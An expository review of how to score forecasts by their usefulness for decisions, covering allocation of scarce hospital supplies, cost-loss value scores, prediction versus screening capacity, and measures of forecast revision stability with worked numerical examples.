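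The per-head split was harder for the forecasters to beat. Over 13 weeks, only the ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, did better. One likely reason is that Omicron reached almost every state within a few weeks, so need per head differed less than it would in an outbreak confined to a few regions. The ensemble's advantage averaged 75 units a day, or half a percent of the stock. Gerding and colleagues point out that a difference in scores may be small compared with the unavoidable errors in delivering supplies. The averages also include at least six weeks in which supplies were ample and the models' scores averaged below 100, so the ensemble's advantage was probably larger when the way supplies were split mattered. Thirteen consecutive weeks of a single wave are too few to show that the advantage would recur.

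The ranking depends partly on the assumed size of the stock. Gerding and colleagues repeated the January comparison for stocks from 200 to 60,000 and found the ranks fairly stable, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from fourth to eighth of the eleven methods when they averaged the scores over that range. Such an average is useful when the planner doesn't yet know the size of the stock, and the planner can weight it toward the more likely sizes.

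The forecasters did not know that anyone would score them this way. They had reported only 23 quantiles for each state, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. They show that scoring forecasts this way after the fact is improper, because the filled-in distribution can lead to a different allocation from the forecaster's own. The discrepancy seems minor between the reported quantiles but could be severe beyond them. A forecasting hub could avoid the problem by announcing the stock in advance and asking each team to submit an allocation.

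### Whose need counts

No ministry made the decisions in this test. It is also a simplification to assume that every admission requires one unit. Not everyone in hospital needs a ventilator, for instance, so a planner dividing ventilators would also have to forecast the share of patients who need one.

The score also gives every unit of unmet need the same weight, wherever it occurs. Planners can choose to give some places more weight. If a missing bed in a poor district counts twice as much as one in a rich district, moving beds one at a time until no move reduces the expected loss leaves the poor district with half the rich district's chance of running short. Suppose both districts expect to need 100 beds, with a standard deviation of 20, and the region has 220. The poor district then gets 116 beds and the rich one 104, and their chances of running short are 21% and 42%. With equal weights,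 each would get 110 beds and have a 31% chance. An evaluator can put the same weights into the score. Agreeing on the weights is harder, and some ideas of fairness cannot be expressed as a sum of losses.

Vaccines raise a different difficulty because, unlike hospital beds, they prevent some of the need they are allocated to meet. An evaluator who sees few cases in a state that received many doses cannot tell whether the forecast was too high or the vaccine worked. To score the forecast, the evaluator would have to estimate how many people would have fallen ill under a different allocation. The score also treats each day as a separate decision, although a ministry can carry unused drugs over to the following week.

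### Scores for other decisions

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, argue that in ordinary flu seasons the usual question is whether to prepare for a severe season, not how to divide a scarce stock. They applied the cost-loss model to forecasts from FluSight, the American flu challenge, made at the start of each season. Their value score compares what a planner would have spent by following a forecast with what the same planner would have spent by relying on the historical frequency of severe seasons:

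$$\text{VS} = \frac{E_{\text{history}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{history}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score below zero means the planner would have done better to ignore the forecast. The models' value scores had no clear relation to their original ranking, which used a version of the logarithmic score. Averaged over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, one model scored 0.47, another scored 0.06 and the other five scored below zero. The evidence is limited because only one of the seven seasons for which Gerlee and colleagues list the best model's forecasts was severe. That model's forecast probability of a severe season was 55% for that season and at most 39% for the others. If the forecast for the severe season had been 35%, planners with a cost-loss ratio of 0.4 or 0.5 would have gained nothing from using the model.

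The value score also distinguishes forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. If outcomes and forecasts follow bell curves, a forecast that is 10 too high has the same expected WIS as one that is 10 too low. But if only the high forecast leads the planner to prepare, its expected expense is higher by $C - pL$, where $C$ is the cost of preparing, $L$ is the loss from being unprepared for a severe season, and $p$ is the true chance of such a season. The high forecast is better when $C$ is less than $pL$.

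Some resources cannot be divided between places. A health department with three outreach teams, for example, has to choose three neighbourhoods. *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models* (Heuton, Muench and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure for such choices called the fraction of best possible reach. It divides the number of events, such as fatal overdoses, in the chosen places by the number in the places that turned out to be the best choices. Researchers have used this measure in a preregistered trial of overdose forecasts in Rhode Island.

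Heuton and colleagues show that choosing the places with the highest expected counts does not always maximise this measure, and they propose ranking places by their expected share of all events instead. That ranking suits the measure but may lead a planner to the worse choice. Suppose a department has one team and two towns. The first town has 3 overdoses every year. The second has none in nine years out of ten and 40 in the tenth, and nobody can predict which year that will be. A team in the second town reaches 4 people a year on average, against 3 in the first. Yet the fraction of best possible reach averages 0.91 for the first town and 0.10 for the second, because a year with 40 overdoses counts no more than a year with 3. Dividing by the best possible result can therefore change which action looks best. The allocation score avoids this by subtracting the best possible result instead.

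Training a model only to choose the right places can also make its forecasts much worse, because only the order of the places then matters. Heuton and colleagues therefore fit the model to the data as closely as possible while requiring it to achieve a set level of reach.

Other proposals connect scores to decisions more loosely. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, add a user-set threshold for usefulness to the weighted interval score (WIS). Gerding and colleagues object that this score does not follow from any stated decision. Bilinski (2025), in *Sunny with a Chance of Hurricane*, turns COVID-19 forecasts into simple calls, such as whether admissions would rise, and weights missed rises against false alarms. The calls were right about 60% to 80% of the time. Officials may find such figures easier to use than a WIS, but Bilinski acknowledges that the measure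 is not a proper score. The method bases each call on the forecast's mean, however harmful each kind of error is, so the call may not be the best action under the forecast.

### Better forecasts or more capacity

On 3 January 2022 the United States had 19,581 admissions, so with 15,000 units at least 4,581 patients would have gone without one, however accurate the forecast. CU-select's allocation would have left another 669 without. A perfect forecast would have reduced this unmet need by only 13%, and meeting the rest would have required more units.

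Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study this choice for programmes that look for the people in greatest need. Let $\beta$ be the share of the population in that group and $\alpha$ the share that the programme can screen. It screens the people with the worst predicted outcomes. If outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, the fraction of the neediest group that it finds is

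$$V = \frac{\Phi_2\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\,\rho\bigr)}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with that correlation both fall below the given points. The square of $\rho$, written $R^2$, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

Suppose 15% of people are in the neediest group, the programme can screen 15% of people, and $R^2$ is 0.15. The programme then finds 32% of the group. Raising $R^2$ to 0.25 increases this to 38%, while screening 25% of people instead increases it to 47%. The gain from screening more people is about 2.3 times the gain from better predictions, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the prediction-access ratio. The programme should expand screening if that costs less than 2.3 times as much as improving the predictions.

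They prove that small improvements in prediction are worth most when a model explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the programme can screen exactly as many people as are in need. Between these extremes the ratio is generally above 1, and it becomes very large when capacity is tiny. A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show which investment is better, because a percentage point of $R^2$ and a percentage point of capacity can't be compared until someone works out what each costs. Better software may cost little to run for a million more people, while each extra interview takes up a caseworker's time. The analysis also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm.

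Records of German jobseekers gave similar results. A machine-learning model predicted how long people would stay unemployed, with an $R^2$ of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. To find 75% of the people at highest risk, the employment office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share at risk. Using a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper, the office would find only 1% to 8% fewer of them than with the complex model. It could make up that difference by screening a few more people.

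*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows how much such conclusions depend on what the planner values. It simulates cash transfers in Ethiopia using a survey of 4,694 households. The government can spend its budget on 100-dollar transfers or on 13-dollar surveys that help it find poor households. The study treats a programme that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% as typical. If success means the number of poor households reached, paying more households does far more good than surveying more, but costs nearly eight times as much per household. These two differences cancel out, so the typical programme already has about the right balance.

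With the same forecasts, households and prices, the answer changed under a welfare measure that gives more weight to the poorest. Under this measure, if one household consumes half as much as another, an extra dollar is worth about eight times as much to it. Finding the very poorest then matters more than reaching many households just below the poverty line, and much of an initial budget should go to surveys first.

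## Stability: how much successive forecasts of the same period change

Scores such as the CRPS and the allocation score compare one forecast with one outcome, so they do not show what it costs planners when forecasts of the same period change. Planners usually receive several such forecasts and may start spending after the first. A district that expects to need 120 beds in a week of January may book agency nurses in December, cancel some when the forecast falls to 108, and pay extra to rebook them when it rises again.

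### Columns, rows and diagonals

Suppose the district forecasts its bed need at the end of every week for each of the next four weeks. This invented table shows its forecasts for weeks 5, 6 and 7:

| Forecast made at the end of | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 100 | | |
| Week 2 | 104 | 100 | |
| Week 3 | 108 | 120 | 100 |
| Week 4 | 110 | 108 | 98 |
| Week 5 | | 114 | 96 |
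| Week 6 | | | 95 |
| Beds needed | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Revision stability is how little successive forecasts of the same period change. Each column shows the successive forecasts for one week. The forecast for week 6 rose by 20, fell by 12 and then rose by 6, while the forecast for week 5 climbed in small steps. *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) calls revision stability "vertical stability". Other researchers write about the lack of it, which they call names such as nervousness, jumpiness and churn.

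Each row of the table shows forecasts made on the same date for different weeks. At the end of week 3, the district forecast 108, 120 and 100 beds for the later weeks in the table. Godahewa and colleagues call smoothness along a row horizontal stability. It can help supply chains, where each company adds a buffer to the orders it receives, so small fluctuations in a shop's sales become large ones at the factory (the bullwhip effect). But they point out that strict smoothness is often undesirable. If a shop has scheduled a promotion, for example, the forecast should rise sharply for that week.

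Performance stability is how consistent the size of a forecaster's errors at a given horizon is from one year to the next, so measuring it requires outcomes as well as forecasts. The one-week-ahead forecasts, on a diagonal, are 110, 114 and 95, and their errors are 2, −2 and 17. Performance stability is separate from how much the forecasts for any one week change.

Godahewa and colleagues also distinguish replicability, the agreement between forecasts made on the same date for the same period. It matters for methods with a random element, which can give different forecasts when run twice on the same data.

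### Measuring revisions

An organisation may already have the data it needs to measure stability. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, describe the common practice of backtesting, in which developers train a method on data before a chosen date and test it on the period after it. If the test periods overlap, the backtest produces several forecasts for the same date.

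Let $f_1, \dots, f_K$ be successive forecasts of one target period, and let $r_k = f_{k+1} - f_k$ be the revisions. The simplest measure is their average size:

$$\text{mean absolute revision} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |r_k|$$

An evaluator can instead average the size of the changes over all the periods that two successive sets of forecasts both cover, as Genov, Ruddick and colleagues (2024) do in *Balancing Forecast Accuracy and Switching Costs in Online Optimization*. This shows how much one update disturbs the whole plan. From the end of week 3 to the end of week 4, the forecasts in the table changed by 2, −12 and −2 beds, an average of 5.3 beds ignoring signs.

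Pritularga and Kourentzes (2024) proposed a measure they call congruence. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, give its formula as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sqrt{\operatorname{var}_h\bigl(\hat{y}_{t|t-h}\bigr)}$$

where $\hat{y}_{t|t-h}$ is the forecast of period $t$ made $h$ periods earlier. In words, it is the standard deviation of the forecasts in each column, averaged over the columns. Lower values mean more congruent forecasts.

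Meteorologists developed several other measures, which Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: A Stability-Aware Metric for Multi-Horizon Forecasting*, review. The flip-flop index of Griffiths and colleagues (2019) measures reversals. It subtracts the range of the forecasts from their total movement and divides by the number of opportunities to reverse:

$$\text{flip-flop index} = \frac{\sum_k |r_k| - (\max_k f_k - \min_k f_k)}{K-2}$$

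If the forecasts only ever move in one direction, their total movement equals their range and the index is zero.

The jumpiness index of Zsoter, Buizza and Richardson (2009) divides the difference between two successive weather forecasts by the average of their standard deviations, so that different horizons and variables can be compared. A district can do the same if its forecaster states a standard deviation with each forecast. Suppose the standard deviations are 16 beds four weeks ahead, then 14, 12 and 10 in the later forecasts. The first revision for week 6 was 20 beds, and dividing it by 15, the average of 16 and 14, gives an index of 1.33. Zsoter and colleagues also named patterns of jumps, such as "flip-flop-flip" for three large jumps in alternating directions, as in week 6.

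Ehret's convergence index (2010) counts how often revisions move a forecast away from the eventual outcome or from one side of it to the other, giving more weight to revisions made close to the date being forecast. Zero means perfect convergence and one means that the forecast constantly diverges and oscillates. In a simplified version that is easy to calculate by hand, each revision scores one point if it moves the forecast further from the outcome and another if it moves it across the outcome. Points count for 1/3, 1/2 or 1 when the new forecast is made three, two or one weeks ahead, and the index is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total.

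The results for the three weeks are as follows, with the mean absolute error for comparison:

| Measure | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute revision | 3.3 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Standard deviation of forecasts | 3.8 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Flip-flop index | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average jumpiness | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Convergence index (simplified) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 6.5 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

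The forecasts for week 7 were the least accurate and moved further from the outcome every time, but they have the best or joint-best value on each of the first four measures. Only the convergence index shows this problem, and the district can't calculate it until the week is over. Weeks 6 and 7 also have the same index value, although the forecasts for week 6 swung and those for week 7 drifted away from the outcome. Ehret recommends using the index together with a measure of accuracy.

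The other measures also have limitations. The standard deviation ignores the order of the forecasts. If the forecasts for week 6 had risen steadily through 100, 108, 114 and 120, their standard deviation would still be 7.4, although the mean absolute revision would fall from 12.7 to 6.7. The flip-flop index is zero for any forecast that only rises, even one that goes from 100 to 200. A forecaster can lower the jumpiness index by overstating the spread.

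A forecaster who predicts 100 beds every week scores zero, the best possible score, on all four measures that don't use the outcome. So does one who always reports the long-run distribution of need, although planning from such forecasts costs the district much more than planning from well-informed ones.

### Equal accuracy, different paths

The forecasts for weeks 5 and 6 have the same absolute error at every horizon: 12, 8, 4 and 2 beds. An accuracy table would therefore show no difference between them. According to Godahewa and colleagues, Pritularga and Kourentzes show that accuracy and congruence summarise the same errors in different ways. The connection is easy to derive. All the forecasts in a column have the same outcome, so the variance of the forecasts equals the variance of their errors, and

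$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k^2 = \bar{e}^{\,2} + \operatorname{var}(f_k)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the mean error for that target period. This is the same split into lean and scatter that Mincer and Zarnowitz used, applied to one period's successive forecasts. For week 5, the mean squared error of 57 consists of 42.25 from the lean and 14.75 from the variance. For week 6, it consists of 2.25 and 54.75.

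When two sequences have the same squared error, the steadier one must therefore be more biased. The four swinging forecasts for week 6 average 110.5 beds, which is 1.5 too low, while the steadily climbing forecasts for week 5 average 6.5 too low. A planner who could wait and average all four forecasts would prefer the swinging ones, but a planner who has to commit money after each forecast has reason to prefer the steady climb.

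### Revisions to the whole distribution

A district that plans for the 0.8 quantile should care about revisions to that quantile, which can differ greatly from revisions to the mean. With the spreads given above, the mean forecast for week 5 rises by 10 beds, but the 0.8 quantile rises by only 5, from 113 to 118, because the distribution narrows as the week approaches. For week 7, the mean falls by 5 and the quantile falls by 10, from 113 to 103. The district's plan therefore changes more for week 7 than for week 5, even though the mean changes more for week 5.

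If planners use different quantiles, an evaluator can measure how far the whole distribution moves. Van Belle and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the quantiles of two forecasts $F$ and $G$:

$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \bigl|F^{-1}(\tau) - G^{-1}(\tau)\bigr|\,d\tau$$

If the mean stays at 100 but the stated spread rises from 20 to 30, the mean absolute revision is zero and the Wasserstein distance is 8. This revision raises the district's plan from 117 beds to 125.

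Ma and colleagues use the squared energy distance instead:

$$d^2(F,G) = \mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $G$. Replacing $G$ with the actual outcome turns the formula into the CRPS, so an evaluator can measure accuracy and revisions in the same way. If the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 beds, a shift of 20 beds has five times the Wasserstein distance of a shift of 4, but about 24 times the squared energy distance. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits a planner who pays for every bed changed, and the squared energy distance suits one who can absorb small changes.

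Zanotti's multi-quantile change (2025) is an alternative that needs less computation and tracks a fixed set of quantiles. Ma and colleagues object that it can't detect changes between or beyond those quantiles, but this matters little to a planner whose own quantile is in the set.

### What the changes cost

Suppose the district updates its plan to the 0.8 quantile every week, and each bed it adds or cancels after the first plan costs half a unit in agency fees and cancelled shifts. For week 5, the plan goes from 113 beds to 116 and then stays at 118, which costs 2.5. For week 6, it goes from 113 to 132, then 118, then 122, and these changes, totalling 37 beds, cost 18.5. With a spread of 10 beds, shortages and empty beds cost a well-run district about 14 a week, which is less than the cost of the week 6 revisions. The district could avoid revisions by waiting for the last forecast, but hiring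 nurses at short notice may cost even more.

Revisions can also bias decisions that a planner can't reverse. Joannes Vermorel, chief executive of the supply-chain software company Lokad, calls this a ratchet effect in an interview published by the company. In his example, a firm reruns its forecast every day and orders stock when forecast demand passes a threshold. An upward fluctuation triggers an order the firm can't reverse, while a downward one only delays the order by a day. The firm orders on the first day the forecast crosses the threshold, which may not be the peak, so Vermorel exaggerates slightly when he says it will invariably order on the day its forecast is highest. The effect can still be large. If a forecast fluctuates independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 units, the highest of 30 daily forecasts is on average about 10 units above their mean. Unbiased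 forecasts can therefore lead to orders that are regularly too early or too large.

Other harms are harder to measure. Van Belle and colleagues warn that people may ignore flood warnings if the forecasts behind them keep changing, and that unstable forecasts may prompt staff to override them without good reason. Such overrides can reduce accuracy, as small manual adjustments often did in the companies that Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied. Van Belle and colleagues also quote a forecaster who told the economist William Nordhaus that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

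Steady forecasts may encourage planners to act early, which Ma and colleagues consider an advantage. But a steady forecast may still be wrong. Zsoter and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the jumpiness of weather forecasts and their error.

### A newsvendor with three chances to order

Van Belle and colleagues built a simulation to isolate the cost of revisions. A newsvendor facing average demand of 20 units can order three, two and one periods before the selling period, and can hire either of two forecasters. Every forecast is an equal mix of two bell curves, one of which is the true distribution of demand. The other is centred too high or too low, by 8 units three periods ahead, 4 units two periods ahead and 2 units one period ahead.

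The stable forecaster's errors stay on the same side each time, while the unstable forecaster's errors switch sides. If true mean demand is 20 and the first error is upward, the stable forecaster's means are 24, 22 and 21, and the unstable forecaster's are 24, 18 and 21. Over 10,000 periods, the two were almost identical in accuracy:

| Periods ahead | CRPS, stable | CRPS, unstable | Change from previous forecast, stable | Change from previous forecast, unstable |
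|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.91 | 2.91 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The changes are Wasserstein distances. The distance between the first and last forecasts is 3.0 for both forecasters, so an evaluator who compared only those two forecasts would also miss the difference between the forecasters.

Each unit costs the newsvendor between 1 and 2 at the first opportunity. At the second, extra units cost 20% to 30% more, and cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its original price. At the third, both the surcharge and the cancellation fee double. Unsold units are worthless. The newsvendor follows one of three strategies:

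- The first is to order the most profitable quantile at each opportunity, as if there were no later chance to revise.
- The second is to follow the median for the first two orders and the most profitable quantile for the last.
- The third is to wait and order everything at the last opportunity, at the higher price.

Because changing an order costs money, the newsvendor adds units only if the order is below one quantile and cancels units only if it is above a higher one. With a selling price of 10 and costs in the middle of their ranges, these quantiles are 0.81 and 0.91 at the second opportunity. A small forecast revision may therefore leave the order unchanged, but a large one will usually change it.

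| Selling price | Strategy | Profit, unstable | Profit, stable | Gain from stability | Periods in which stable earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best quantile each time | 162.46 | 163.81 | 0.83% | 81% |
| 10 | Median first | 162.40 | 164.41 | 1.24% | 77% |
| 10 | Wait | 150.67 | 150.67 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | Best quantile each time | 63.61 | 64.96 | 2.12% | 80% |
| 5 | Median first | 63.21 | 65.39 | 3.49% | 76% |
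| 5 | Wait | 52.26 | 52.26 | 0% | 50% |

When the newsvendor ordered early, it made more profit with the stable forecaster. The gain was about the same at both prices, between 1.35 and 2.2 per period, and is a higher percentage at the lower price only because profit was lower there. Stability made no difference to a newsvendor who waited, since only the last forecast mattered. But waiting reduced profit by 11 to 14 per period, so even with the unstable forecaster, the newsvendor did much better by ordering early and paying for the revisions.

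The best strategy also depended on the forecaster. Ordering the median first and adding units later worked better with the stable forecaster, while ordering the most profitable quantile from the start worked slightly better with the unstable one.

Part of the gain arises because the newsvendor accepts every forecast without adjusting it. The errors in this simulation halve at each step, so anyone who knew the pattern could work out the true mean from the first two forecasts. The unstable forecaster's first two means are 24 and 18, which give (24 + 2 × 18)/3 = 20. The stable forecaster's are 24 and 22, which give 2 × 22 − 24 = 20. A newsvendor who made this correction would earn the same with either forecaster. Real forecast errors are much less regular, so few planners could do this, but a planner who knows that a forecaster tends to overreact can at least give less weight to the latest change.

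Van Belle and colleagues present the simulation as a toy example, and the size of the gain depends on the surcharges and fees they chose. But the simulation shows that two forecasters can be indistinguishable on a proper score at every horizon and still be worth different amounts to the same planner.

### Congruence and stock

Pritularga and Kourentzes tested congruence in stock control, using simulated demand and the records of a manufacturer of everyday consumer goods. According to Van Belle and colleagues, accuracy and congruence were only weakly correlated, and methods with good congruence and acceptable accuracy often led to better stock decisions than the most accurate methods did.

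In their simulations, Pritularga and Kourentzes knew the process that generated demand, so they could calculate how much an ideal forecast would change as new data arrived. Forecasts that changed less than that were desirable for stock control, provided they did not lose much accuracy. This result goes further than the newsvendor simulation, which held accuracy equal, and suggests that a firm may gain from forecasts that underreact to new data, at least where its ordering rule turns every revision into a new order.

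In the Lokad interview, Kourentzes adds that more congruent forecasts led to decisions that were more consistent over time and took less effort. He argues that planners can allow for errors more easily when forecasts fail predictably. He recommends shortlisting accurate methods, then choosing the most congruent. Testing accuracy first rules out the forecaster who always predicts 100 beds.

### Switching costs in battery schedules

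Genov and colleagues studied a case where planners revise far more often. They used a year of hourly data from 17 homes in Fontana, California, each with a battery. A program forecast electricity use for the next 24 hours and scheduled the batteries to reduce electricity costs and carbon emissions. Genov and colleagues tested the program on seven homes they had left out when developing the forecasting model. They varied how long it kept to each schedule, from 1 to 12 hours, before making a new forecast and schedule.

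In this setting, switching costs are mainly the cost of ramping, which means changing the load on the grid quickly from one hour to the next. Genov and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much more a program pays than one with perfect foresight. If it keeps to each plan for $v$ hours, the limit is

$$\frac{A}{v} + B\sqrt{1 - a^{2(v+1)}}$$

where $A$ grows with the switching cost, $B$ grows with the harm done by forecast errors, and $a$, between 0 and 1, describes how long the effects of a forecasting error last. The first term falls as the program commits for longer, because it switches plans less often. The second rises, because the forecasts get older. If switching is expensive enough, the best commitment is longer than one hour. They also show that smaller revisions put a lower ceiling on switching costs, as long as small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the plan.

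The experiment gave more modest support. When the program planned from a single forecast, updating every hour was still best, even with switching costs. When it planned for 75 possible scenarios at once, committing for three hours was best, but the published score was only slightly lower than for one hour (0.873 against 0.875, where 1 is roughly the result without batteries). Using scenarios made a much larger difference. With hourly updates, it lowered the score from 0.899 to 0.875.

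Genov and colleagues also correlated the properties of the forecasts with the score across the commitment periods. A lower score is better, so a negative correlation for revisions means larger revisions went with better results.

| Forecast property | Single forecast, no switching costs | Single forecast, switching costs | Scenarios, no switching costs | Scenarios, switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
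| Size of errors | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Size of revisions | −0.94 | −0.62 | −0.86 | −0.06 |
| Change from hour to hour within a forecast | −0.27 | 0.17 | −0.29 | 0.47 |

Larger revisions correlated with better results in every column, probably because a program that updates more often has both fresher information and larger revisions. For scenarios, the correlation almost disappeared once switching costs were included. Because accuracy and stability changed together whenever the commitment period changed, the correlations can't show that more stable forecasts perform better even at equal accuracy, although Ma and colleagues cite the study for that claim. A direct test would compare two forecasters with equal errors but different revisions on the same batteries, as Van Belle and colleagues did for the newsvendor problem.

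The last row of the table suggests that how smooth a forecast is from hour to hour may matter more here. When switching costs were counted, forecasts that varied more between hours were associated with worse results. This makes sense if the main cost comes from changing the load quickly, because a jagged forecast can produce a jagged schedule even if nobody revises the forecast.

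## How much a forecast should change

Forecasters should respond to new information, but a forecaster who never changes a forecast gets the best score on most measures of revision stability. The right amount of change depends on how much the forecaster has learned, which an evaluator can work out from past forecasts and outcomes.

### Revisions nobody could have predicted

Suppose a forecaster has revised upward three times in a row, and such runs usually continue. The forecaster can then expect the next revision to be upward too, and should already have included it in the current forecast. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available to the forecaster at the time. Outsiders rarely know what that information was, so he tested the weaker condition that past revisions should not help predict later revisions or the final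 error.

The condition also determines how large the revisions should be. Let $e_k$ be the error of the $k$-th forecast of a target period and $r_k$ the revision that follows it. The revision removes part of the error and leaves the rest, so $e_k = r_k + e_{k+1}$. Squaring both sides gives

$$e_k^2 = r_k^2 + 2\,r_k e_{k+1} + e_{k+1}^2$$

If revisions don't predict the errors that remain after them, the middle term averages zero. Adding up over $K$ successive forecasts then gives

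$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_k^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e_1^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[e_K^2\bigr]$$

A forecast's squared revisions should, on average, add up to the fall in its squared error. If a district's forecasts of bed need are unbiased and the standard deviation of their errors falls from 20 beds to 12 as the week approaches, the squared revisions should add up to 400 − 144 = 256 on average. A larger total suggests overreaction to new information, and a smaller one suggests that the forecasts are updated too slowly.

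Suppose a forecast is revised only once, and the news that arrives before the revision justifies a change with a standard deviation of 16 beds. Three forecasters see the same news. The first changes the forecast by half as much as the news justifies, the second by the full amount, and the third by 1.5 times that amount.

| Forecaster | Error spread before | Error spread after | Fall in error variance | Variance of revisions |
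|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sluggish | 20 | 14.4 | 192 | 64 |
| Efficient | 20 | 12 | 256 | 256 |
| Overreacting | 20 | 14.4 | 192 | 576 |

The sluggish and overreacting forecasters are equally accurate at both dates, so an accuracy table doesn't distinguish them. A stability measure ranks the sluggish forecaster first, even though the efficient one is more accurate. Comparing revisions with errors reveals both faults and how large a correction each needs. A planner could correct them by doubling the sluggish forecaster's revisions and taking back a third of the overreacting forecaster's. By the standard used earlier for detecting bias, the district would need about 23 independent weeks to detect either fault.

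The invented forecasts for weeks 5 and 6 in the previous section show the same contrast. Squared error fell by 140 for both weeks, but the squared revisions totaled 36 for week 5 and 580 for week 6. Week 7 looked the steadiest, with squared revisions of only 9, but its squared error rose by 145, so even those small revisions were unjustified. A single week proves nothing, since even an efficient forecaster will sometimes be unlucky.

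The total variance of the revisions does not depend on how often the forecaster updates, but the total number of beds changed does. If revisions follow a bell curve, one revision with a standard deviation of 16 beds changes the forecast by 12.8 beds on average. Four revisions that convey the same information each have a standard deviation of 8 and change it by an average of 6.4 beds, or 25.5 in total. A district that follows every revision and pays for each bed it adds or cancels would pay twice as much with four revisions. It could avoid this by updating its plan less often, even if the forecaster changed nothing.

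The rule applies to forecasts of the mean, but other parts of the distribution should change in predictable ways. If expected need stays at 100 while the spread narrows from 20 to 12, the 0.8 quantile falls from 117 to 110 without any news about the mean. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated variances shrink as the date approaches, as they should. They also show that efficiency tests designed for means are unsuitable for variances.

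### Sluggish economists

Nordhaus applied his test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had examined about 1,200 revisions by major forecasters between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, which was consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. They also found some sign that forecasters moved towards a consensus.

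Some of this smoothing may be deliberate. The forecaster in Nordhaus's example smoothed forecasts to please customers, and Ma and colleagues cite research by Scotese (1994) indicating that Federal Reserve forecasters may have given up some short-term accuracy for consistency. Whatever the motive, a planner who knows about the smoothing can treat each revision as the start of a larger one.

A single annual forecast has few revisions, so tests on one target year have little power. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows how to pool revisions across several target periods, and the district could pool them across weeks.

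### The same test for probabilities

If a forecaster gives the chance of an event, such as a surge in patients, an evaluator can apply a similar test without waiting for the outcome. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability stated at time $t$. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of squared changes and uncertainty as $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that for anyone who updates correctly by the rules of probability,

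$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_{\text{first}}(1-\pi_{\text{first}}) - \pi_{\text{last}}(1-\pi_{\text{last}})\bigr]$$

Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

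This is the same calculation as for beds, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no event. The evaluator can therefore calculate the variance from the stated probability alone. If a bed forecast gives only a mean, the evaluator has to wait for the forecast errors to estimate the variance.

A single forecast that keeps swinging is weak evidence of a fault. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a correct forecaster starts with a 50% chance of a surge, the forecast's total movement will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. A forecaster who alternated between 50% and 80% would need 23 swings to reach that total. Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single case, since the chance of getting through a winter without an outbreak can correctly rise every week until the winter is over. The test is much more useful when an evaluator averages it over many events. However, it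 measures how strongly forecasts drift back towards 50%, so it cannot detect mistakes in updating from exactly 50%.

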